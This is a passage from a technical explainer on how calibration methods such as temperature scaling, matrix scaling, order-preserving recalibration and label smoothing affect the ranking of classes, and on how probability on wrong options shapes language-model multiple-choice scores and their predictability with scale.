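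Flattening can also change how forecasts rank by top probability. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, the forecast (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) starts with a higher top probability than (0.512, 0.463, 0.025). At a temperature of 3, the top probabilities become 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses.

Two forecasts change places whenever the temperature at which they tie lies between 1 and the chosen temperature, so how often this happens depends on the data. The two photographs tie at a temperature of about 0.81 and are swapped at every lower temperature. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two forecasts tie only at isolated temperatures, but the chosen temperature does not have to be one of these for a swap to occur.

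Recalibration can also change the order of examples by their probability for one class, which can change the AUC for that class. For example, the forecasts U = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and V = (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) both give class A a probability of 0.40. After scaling with a temperature of 0.5, U gives A 0.47 and V gives it 0.34. With a temperature of 2, U gives A 0.37 and V gives it 0.40. If the label is A, the two forecasts have the same log loss before scaling but different log losses after it.

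### Answering only when confident

The order of examples matters in selective classification, where a classifier answers only if its confidence is above some threshold and leaves the other examples to, say, a human expert. Its coverage is the share of examples it answers. Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but answers all the examples it would get right before any it would get wrong. If the overall accuracy is 80%, the ideal classifier makes no mistakes up to 80% coverage, and at 90% coverage it is right on 0.80/0.90 = 89% of its answers. The selective classification gap is the difference between the ideal and the actual accuracy, which they average over all levels of coverage.

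Rabanser and Papernot tested three image networks on CIFAR-100 with and without temperature scaling, which lowered the calibration error of every network but left the gap almost unchanged. For the smallest network, the calibration error fell from 0.142 to 0.008 while the gap went from 0.086 to 0.085, according to a machine-written summary on the website Papernotes. Averaging the forecasts of five separately trained networks reduced the gap to 0.065. Averaging can reorder examples substantially because networks tend to disagree more on difficult ones. Rabanser and Papernot report the same pattern for the language model Gemma 3 on two multiple-choice tests.

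Earlier studies disagreed about whether calibration helps selective classification. Rabanser and Papernot cite Zhu and others (2022) as arguing that it can make selective classification worse, and Galil and others (2023) as finding that temperature scaling sometimes improves it. Both results are possible because a swap in the ranking can put either the right or the wrong answer ahead.

No method could completely close the gap to the ideal classifier, because that classifier in effect has access to the labels. If V gives the true probabilities for a hundred photographs, the best answer is right on 55 of them, and nothing in the photographs shows which 55. Gemma 3's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of one test's questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

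### Methods that can reorder the classes

Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by that class's own multiplier and adds its own constant. Adding a constant to a class's logit multiplies its probability by a fixed factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the factor for B is 1.3, W becomes (0.40, 0.455, 0.25). Dividing by the total, 1.105, gives (0.362, 0.412, 0.226), so B overtakes A.

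If the classifier really underestimates B and the classes occur in the proportions 36%, 41% and 23% when it forecasts W, the swap raises accuracy on these examples from 36% to 41%. If W was right and the factor of 1.3 came from chance in a small calibration set, the swap lowers accuracy from 40% to 35%.

Matrix scaling is more flexible, since each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. It has 110 parameters for ten classes and about a million for a thousand classes, so it can easily fit chance patterns. Dirichlet calibration is matrix scaling with a penalty that discourages extreme parameters.

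Another approach recalibrates one class at a time:

1. For each class, learn a function that turns its probability into the frequency with which the class occurs. Histogram binning uses the frequency in each bin. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down.

2. Apply each class's function to its probability.

3. Divide the results by their total.

Each class has its own function, so recalibration can change the order of the classes. Suppose the three functions turn W into 0.36, 0.42 and 0.27. These add up to 1.05, and dividing by that sum gives a final forecast of (0.343, 0.400, 0.257), which ranks B first. The division also undoes part of the correction, because B occurs 42% of the time when its function gives 0.42, but the final forecast gives it 40%.

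Class-by-class methods cannot repair every misordering. The six-order classifier already has perfect class-wise calibration, so class-by-class functions would leave it unchanged, as would vector scaling fitted to its probabilities on enough data. Matrix scaling can lower this classifier's log loss because it can adjust B and C according to the probability of A. No recalibration can help the constant classifier, which gives day and night scenes the same forecast.

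In practice, these methods often lower accuracy. *h-calibration* (2025) compared about twenty of them and found that most did so, including histogram binning, isotonic regression, vector scaling and matrix scaling. Two methods raised average accuracy, by at most 0.09%. In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (Zhan and Shen, 2026), histogram binning raised the error rate by 1.44 percentage points on CIFAR-100, to 22.22%, and by 2.12 points on ImageNet, to 19.86%.

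### Recalibration that keeps the whole order

Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, asked which recalibration functions leave every top-k prediction unchanged. The answer is exactly those that keep the full order of the classes, including ties. If the top one, the top two and so on all stay the same, each class must keep its place. They also proved that every continuous function of this kind can be built as follows:

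1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest.

2. Choose a new gap between each logit and the next one down. It must be positive if the two differ and zero if they are equal.

3. Choose any value for the lowest logit, and add the gaps back up to get the others.

4. Return each new logit to its class.

For W, the gaps between neighboring log-probabilities are 0.13 and 0.34. Temperature scaling has to multiply both gaps by the same number, but this construction could, for example, set both to 0.30, which gives (0.44, 0.32, 0.24).

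In the experiments, a small neural network chose the gaps. The experiments also included two restricted versions. One treats all classes alike, so swapping two input logits only swaps the corresponding outputs. The other, called diagonal, applies the same increasing function to every logit. The table gives results for 14 combinations of image collection and network, with calibration error measured relative to the original network and averaged over the combinations.

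| Method | Can it reorder classes? | Relative calibration error | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | 0.42 | None |
| Dirichlet calibration | Yes | 0.49 | −0.3 to +0.3 |
| Matrix scaling with a penalty | Yes | 0.50 | −1.1 to +0.4 |
| Unrestricted neural network | Yes | 0.66 | −33.4 to 0 |
| Order-preserving, general | No | 0.41 | None |
| Order-preserving, classes treated alike | No | 0.33 | None |
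| Order-preserving, diagonal | No | 0.27 | None |

The general order-preserving version was barely better than temperature scaling, so keeping the order does not explain all of the improvement. The two restricted versions did best, probably because they had less freedom to fit chance patterns. These figures are for the top class. Dirichlet calibration had the lowest class-wise error, at 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the diagonal version.

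*Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) builds on the diagonal version. It also applies one function to every logit, but trains the function to be invertible instead of constraining it to increase. Zhan and Shen found that this training does not always preserve the ranking. In four of ten runs on ImageNet, the function decreased over an interval that contained 32% to 55% of all test logits, which reversed the order of many classes. Accuracy did not change, and the calibration errors were in the same range as in the other runs.

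Those errors went unnoticed because they involved only very unlikely classes. The reversed logits were below 0 and the top logits were above 4.3, so before recalibration each of these classes had less than 1.4% of the top class's probability. A user who sees only the top few classes would not be affected, but a long shortlist could be misordered.

Zhan and Shen's own method gives each example its own increasing function. Two examples with the same top logit can need different corrections. Among CIFAR-100 images with a top logit between 10 and 11, the network was overconfident by 18 percentage points on the half with the smaller gap between the first and second probabilities, and by 4 points on the other half. The method works like this:

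1. Take the two largest probabilities in the forecast as a summary of the example.

2. Feed this summary and each logit into a small neural network, which outputs a correction for that logit.

3. Add the correction to the logit and multiply the sum by a fixed positive number.

A limit on the small network's weights ensures that the correction changes more slowly than the logit. If one logit is higher than another by 1, their corrections differ by at most 0.99, so the higher logit stays higher. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 11.77% for the original network, 4.44% after temperature scaling, 3.76% for the diagonal method, 3.43% for the invertible method and 1.89% for the new method. On ImageNet, the diagonal, invertible and new methods had nearly equal errors of 0.45%, 0.41% and 0.39%.

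Keeping the whole order may be stricter than necessary. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on classifiers that label every pixel of an image, distinguishes this requirement from the weaker one of keeping only the top class. Under the weaker requirement, a method that uses a different correction for each predicted class can learn to give C more probability and B less when A is on top, which is the correction the six-order classifier needs. A method that has to keep the whole order can adjust the probabilities of whichever classes rank second and third, but it can't adjust B and C specifically.

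In the largest comparison so far, the best method for three or more classes was one that is free to reorder them. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. They ranked methods by how much each improved the Brier score, which also reflects any damage to the classifier's ability to tell classes apart. The best method was structured matrix scaling, a version of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the numbers of classes and examples. On the image benchmark, it beat about 95% of the other methods on average. Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration were hardly better than temperature scaling.

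Class-by-class methods did well with few classes. The best of them, which fits a smooth curve for each class, beat structured matrix scaling more often than not on datasets with three classes but fell behind once datasets with four to six classes were included. Binning methods did worse than no recalibration on the main collection of tabular datasets, although they ranked well on the usual calibration error.

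The benchmark did not include the diagonal method or its successors, and Zhan and Shen did not test structured matrix scaling, so it is unclear which of the two approaches is better. A practical advantage of order-preserving methods is that nobody has to recheck the classifier's accuracy.

### Label smoothing and distillation

Label smoothing is meant to prevent overconfidence during training, before any recalibration. It moves a small part of the label's probability to the other classes. With three classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). Pushing the network's top probability all the way to 1 then no longer lowers the training loss.

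Smoothing also changes how the loss treats the wrong classes. Log loss is the same for U and V with an ordinary label of A, but with the smoothed label it is 0.935 for U and 0.975 for V, so training favors an even spread over the wrong classes. In principle, this preserves the order of the classes. If W gives the true probabilities, the best forecast under smoothing is (0.393, 0.348, 0.258), which has the same order with slightly smaller gaps. But a large network may fit its training labels almost exactly, and the smoothed label gives every wrong class the same 0.033, however much that class resembles the true one.

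The lost differences matter in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns from the probabilities of a teacher network. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a car 0.90 for "car", 0.08 for "truck" and 0.02 for "cat". The student learns that this car looks more like a truck than a cat, which the label does not show. Raising the temperature to 3 makes this easier to see by changing the probabilities to 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16. If the teacher gives 0.05 to both wrong classes, no temperature can separate them.

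Müller, Kornblith and Hinton tested this in 2019. According to *Alternating Training-based Label Smoothing Enhances Prompt Generalization* (2025), they found that label smoothing pulled examples of the same class into tight clusters. The logits lost information about which classes are similar, and the networks became worse teachers for student networks. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) found a related loss in networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images when the input also contained an irrelevant handwritten digit. Smoothing left much less information about the digit in the networks' internal activations. Losing that information is harmless and often desirable, but a student may need the similarities between classes.

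*MaxSup* (2025) mentions work by Chandrasegaran and others, who found that a teacher trained with label smoothing can still improve distillation noticeably if the temperature is low.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) tested how much students gain from the teacher's ordering of the wrong classes by replacing the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. Students trained this way, or with label smoothing, were at least as accurate as distilled students, but only the distilled students became more like the teacher, especially in their mistakes. The teacher's ordering therefore affects what a student learns even when it does not improve accuracy.

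*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found similar gains from distillation and label smoothing on the full CIFAR datasets, but only distillation still helped with less data. The difference makes sense if the teacher's probabilities contain information that the student could otherwise learn only from more examples.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that distillation helps language models most on tokens (words or pieces of words) that are hard to predict, while label smoothing should help most on easy ones. The paper presents this as proof that the two methods work differently, but the evidence is weaker than that because the paper measured the benefit of distillation and only calculated the benefit of label smoothing from a formula.

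*Label Smoothing++* (2025) is designed to keep the advantages of label smoothing without treating all wrong classes alike. It divides the smoothed probability among the wrong classes differently for each true class, so "truck" can get more than "cat" when the label is "car".

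## How does the probability on wrong answers affect language-model test scores?

A multiple-choice test treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are the options of each question, with the correct option as the true class. But the model spreads its probability over every text it could write next, so the listed options may get only a small part of it.

### How a model gets a score

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. At each point it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 or more. An evaluator can turn these probabilities into a test score in three steps:

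1. For each option, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. People usually add the logarithms instead, which gives the option's log-probability.

2. Ignore every text that is not a listed option, and divide each option's probability by the total for the listed options, so that they sum to one. This is called renormalizing.

3. Take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

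Step 2 divides every option's probability by the same number, so it cannot change the model's answer. The Brier score still needs this step because it evaluates a forecast over the listed options.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to present the options. Cloze scoring adds one option at a time to the question, so the model's input never includes the others. Lettered scoring lists all the options in the question and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on.

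Cloze scoring favors short options because it multiplies the probabilities of an option's tokens, and every extra token lowers the product. Suppose "bath" is one token with a probability of 0.10, and "whirlpool bath" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.90, whose product is about 0.04. "Bath" wins, although "whirlpool bath" has the higher average log-probability per token, −1.07 against −2.30. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes two corrections. One divides the log-probability by the option's length in characters, and the other compares the option's probability with its probability without the question. Either can change which option ranks first.

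This kind of scoring is now used mostly for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, uses log-probabilities for base models and has the others write out an answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) also has models with closed weights write out an answer, because their probabilities were not available.

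### Two probabilities for the same correct answer

"The probability of the correct answer" can mean its probability among all possible texts, before step 2, or its share among the listed options, after step 2. The two can move differently. Suppose a small model and a larger one answer the same three-option question, with the correct option listed first:

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
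| Probabilities among all texts | 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.01 |
| Total on the listed options | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities after renormalizing | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 |
| Log loss before renormalizing | 3.219 | 2.526 |
| Log loss after renormalizing | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Brier score | 0.540 | 0.665 |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

After renormalizing, the forecasts are U and V. Compared with the smaller model, the larger model gives the correct option twice as much probability among all texts and the same share of the options' total probability, but it picks a wrong answer. Renormalizing adds the logarithm of that total to the log loss, so the wrong options affect log loss only after this step.

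Published results use both the correct option's own probability and its share after renormalizing over the answer options. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) computes its "average probability of the correct choice" from the correct option's text alone, adjusted for length. Schaeffer and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on predicting test scores, treat the renormalized share as one of the standard measures.

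### More probability on the listed options

With cloze scoring, a model may put probability on a correct answer that is worded differently from the listed one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge themselves in water. The options are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", but a model might put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not listed.

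They measured the total probability on the listed options, which limits how much other wordings can affect the answer. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other texts. Even if all of it belonged to rewordings of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45, which is still below 0.55. If the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options, other wordings cannot change the answer. In the small model's forecast above, the leftover is 0.90 and the gap is 0.01, so other wordings could easily change it.

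Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six then-current models on three multiple-choice tests, varying how the prompt showed the options and how many solved examples came first. With lettered options and one solved example, nearly all the probability fell on the listed options, so the two meanings of "the probability of the correct answer" were almost the same.

Accuracy did not always rise with the total probability a model gave the answer options. For FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, the rank correlation between accuracy and the average total was 1.00 on all three tests, although its training data included two of them. The correlation was negative on all three tests for two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, and as low as −0.91 for OPT 30B. Both base models did best when the prompt did not show the options, the format closest to the plain text they learned from.

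On MMLU, a test covering 57 school and professional subjects, showing the models the options without the question raised the average total probability on those options from 0% to 67%, while accuracy changed by only about 6 percentage points. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and the total by only 3. A model can learn from the list of options which texts are acceptable, but it uses the question to decide which of them to prefer, and accuracy depends only on that preference.

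### How the scores follow training compute

Companies want to know how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. Average log loss on ordinary text falls smoothly as models and their training data grow, but scores on particular tests have been harder to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the step at which predictability is lost.

They tested five families of base models on twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge. The models have up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and are small and old by 2026 standards. The Pythia family, for example, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight copies of each saved during training.

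For each question and each family, they calculated the rank correlation between the model's score and the computing power used to train it. They then counted how many questions had a correlation above a given threshold. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the results were:

| Score for each question | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option among all texts | About 90% |
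| Its probability among all texts | About 90% |
| Its probability after renormalizing | About 40% |
| Brier score | Almost unchanged from 40% |
| Accuracy | Lower still |

The first two rows agree because turning a log-probability back into a probability does not change the order of the models. The large drop comes from renormalizing, which brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Across all the benchmarks, families and ways of summarizing the correlations, the scores came out in this order at least 82% of the time.

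The Brier score is often recommended as a smoother substitute for accuracy, but it could not restore the correlation because it uses the renormalized probabilities.

Part of the last drop, from the Brier score to accuracy, comes from ties, because every model's accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1. Even if the larger half of the models all get a question right and the smaller half all get it wrong, the rank correlation between model size and accuracy is only 0.87. If only the largest tenth get it right, the correlation is 0.52. Ties do not affect the drop from 90% to 40%, since models rarely give exactly the same probability.

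The 90% figure is also less impressive than it looks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the correct and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows. A model trained on more text gives more probability to any sensible continuation, including wrong answers. The raw probability of the correct option may therefore be easy to predict partly because it measures general fluency.

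### Why the shifts do not average out

Schaeffer and colleagues explain that shifts in probability among the wrong options do not cancel out over a large test, because accuracy and the Brier score are not linear in the probabilities.

Suppose a test has a hundred questions, each with a correct option A and two wrong options, B and C. A small model gives them probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) on every question and gets every question right. A larger model gives (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) on fifty questions and (0.40, 0.05, 0.55) on the other fifty. Each option's average probability is the same for both models, but the larger model gets every question wrong because it always gives one wrong option a higher probability than A. Its Brier score is also worse, at 0.665 on every question compared with 0.540 for the small model.

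Other shifts, like the swap from W to W′, change neither the answer nor the Brier score. The effect depends on how close the strongest wrong option is to the correct one, which averages over many questions don't show. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. They leave open whether this would work, because the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability of the correct one.

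Accuracy on a whole benchmark may still be predictable under this explanation, because all the reported correlations are for single questions. If the share of questions on which a wrong option gets the highest probability shrinks steadily as models grow, accuracy will rise steadily, even if nobody can predict which questions will change.

### Later work on predicting test scores

Later results are mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved predictably on only 18 (39%) as the models' log loss on ordinary text fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, went up and down, got worse or showed no trend. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another. The studies offered different numbers of answer options, which may explain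 the difference, but they also used different models and wording.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple formula to twelve benchmarks:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, it ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points.

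Predicting the log-probability of the correct answer first and then converting it to accuracy gave errors about three times as large. So although log-probability is easier to predict on a single question, this was not a good way to predict accuracy on a whole benchmark. The formula worked in experiments with the same mixture of training data and a fixed ratio of data to model size, and only above a minimum amount of compute that differed by task. The 46 tasks came from less uniform experiments, so the two results do not contradict each other.

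The raw probability can still be useful when models are small. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text to see whether small models can show which collection will produce the best large one. It compared several scores for the small models and judged each by how often it picked the collection that gave the higher accuracy at one billion parameters.

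On five of the ten tests, the raw probability that small models gave the correct option was a better guide to the target-size model than accuracy or the renormalized probability. The total probability on all the options, right and wrong, did about as well. This supports the idea that both totals and raw probabilities partly measure whether a model has read about the subject. As the small models approached the target size, accuracy and the renormalized probability tended to become the better guides. A small model may know too little for its ranking of the options to be informative, whereas near the target size the ranking is what the evaluator wants to predict.

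Some of the irregularity may come from how small models are trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the loss on ordinary text showed no clear trend when they tried 4 or 16 training settings per model size, but showed an accurate trend when they tried 256. They also note that better test measures reduce the irregularity in test scores but don't remove it.

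### The wrong options come from the test's authors

The rank of the correct option depends on which wrong options are listed with it. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) points out that a model can get a question right because the few other options seem even less plausible than the correct one. It proposes combining the options of several questions into one list. With five questions of four options each, the model chooses from 20 options for each question, and a random guess is right 5% of the time instead of 25%.

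The small model from the table gives the correct option a probability of 0.04 and each wrong one 0.03. If options from other questions are added and the model gives one of them 0.05, it gets the question wrong, although its probability for the correct option has not changed. A model that recognizes the correct answer still gets the question right, provided that none of the added options is also correct.

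### Questions with several correct answers

Probabilities that sum to one suit questions with exactly one correct option. If two options are correct, each has a probability of 1 of being correct, so the two probabilities sum to 2. A forecast that must sum to one can give them at most 0.5 each, or 0.33 each if three are correct.

This matters for decision models, a new kind of commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. The models had to choose the software tools needed for a request (MetaTool), the passages that support an answer (HotpotQA) and the articles of a human rights convention that a state had violated (ECtHR). Most questions had ten options.

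One HotpotQA question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Answering it takes two passages, one with each woman's date of birth. Jev gave Rubin's passage a probability of 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07. It correctly ranked both above every other passage, but the 0.07 makes Sharapova's passage look almost irrelevant.

The table shows how common this was. The gap is the average difference between the highest and lowest probabilities given to correct options, in percentage points. The next column is the share of lists in which every correct option ranked above every wrong one. The last column comes from a separate test in which the list was five copies of one correct option.

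| Model | Task | Gap between correct options | All correct options ranked on top | Gap between identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | MetaTool | 74 | 73% | 18 |
| Jev | HotpotQA | 60 | 82% | 26 |
| Jev | ECtHR | 58 | 79% | 17 |
| d1 | MetaTool | 55 | 70% | 77 |
| d1 | HotpotQA | 55 | 85% | 69 |
| d1 | ECtHR | 57 | 76% | 37 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | MetaTool | 55 | 52% | 79 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | HotpotQA | 57 | 70% | 75 |
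| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | ECtHR | 61 | 73% | 51 |

Even among lists with a perfect split between correct and wrong options, 28% to 50% had a correct option that got less than an equal share of the probability, which is 0.10 in a list of ten.

A low probability on a correct option here mostly means that another correct option has the rest of the probability. When Munot removed the top correct option from the MetaTool lists, Jev's average probability for the other correct option rose from 0.11 to 0.71, which is close to what renormalizing the remaining probabilities would give.

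The copies test shows that relevance alone does not determine the split. Five identical options should get 0.20 each. Each copy had a different random name, because the models' interfaces reject exact duplicates, and Munot rotated the list so that every copy appeared once in every position. The model d1 chose whichever copy came first in at least 97% of its answers. Jev's gaps were much smaller, and some may be random variation. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, notes that Jev's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Any such variation widens the gap, because the gap compares the highest copy with the lowest.

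Some providers recommend selecting every option above a probability threshold. Munot chose the best threshold for each model and task on the test data itself, which favors the method, but the method still selected exactly the correct options in only 34% to 64% of lists. The best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08. A single threshold can't work well when the number of correct options varies. For a forecast of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the threshold must be between 0.3 and 0.5 if only the top option is correct, but below 0.2 if all three are.

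These results are consistent with the good calibration found on questions with one correct option. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) found that Jev's probabilities over options were well calibrated on 37 datasets. On lists with exactly one correct option, Munot found expected calibration errors of 3 and 8 percentage points for Jev and 1 to 14 across the three models. When two options are correct, a model that splits its probability evenly between them has a top probability of 0.5, but its top option is always correct, so it looks underconfident on confidence calibration. A model that gives 0.93 to one of the correct options looks much better calibrated.

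The natural alternative is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each option, since those probabilities do not have to sum to one, but this worked worse. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the best threshold selected exactly the correct options less often than with lists. The calibration error was 3 to 9 points, but this average includes many easy answers with probabilities near zero, mostly about wrong options. Without the answers below 0.1, the error was 8 to 18 points.

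The wording also mattered. When asked whether each passage supports the answer to the tennis question, Jev gave "yes" a probability of 0.31 for Rubin's passage and 0.14 for Sharapova's. When asked whether each passage is needed, it gave 0.61 and 0.40. The low figures may be partly reasonable, because neither passage answers the question alone.
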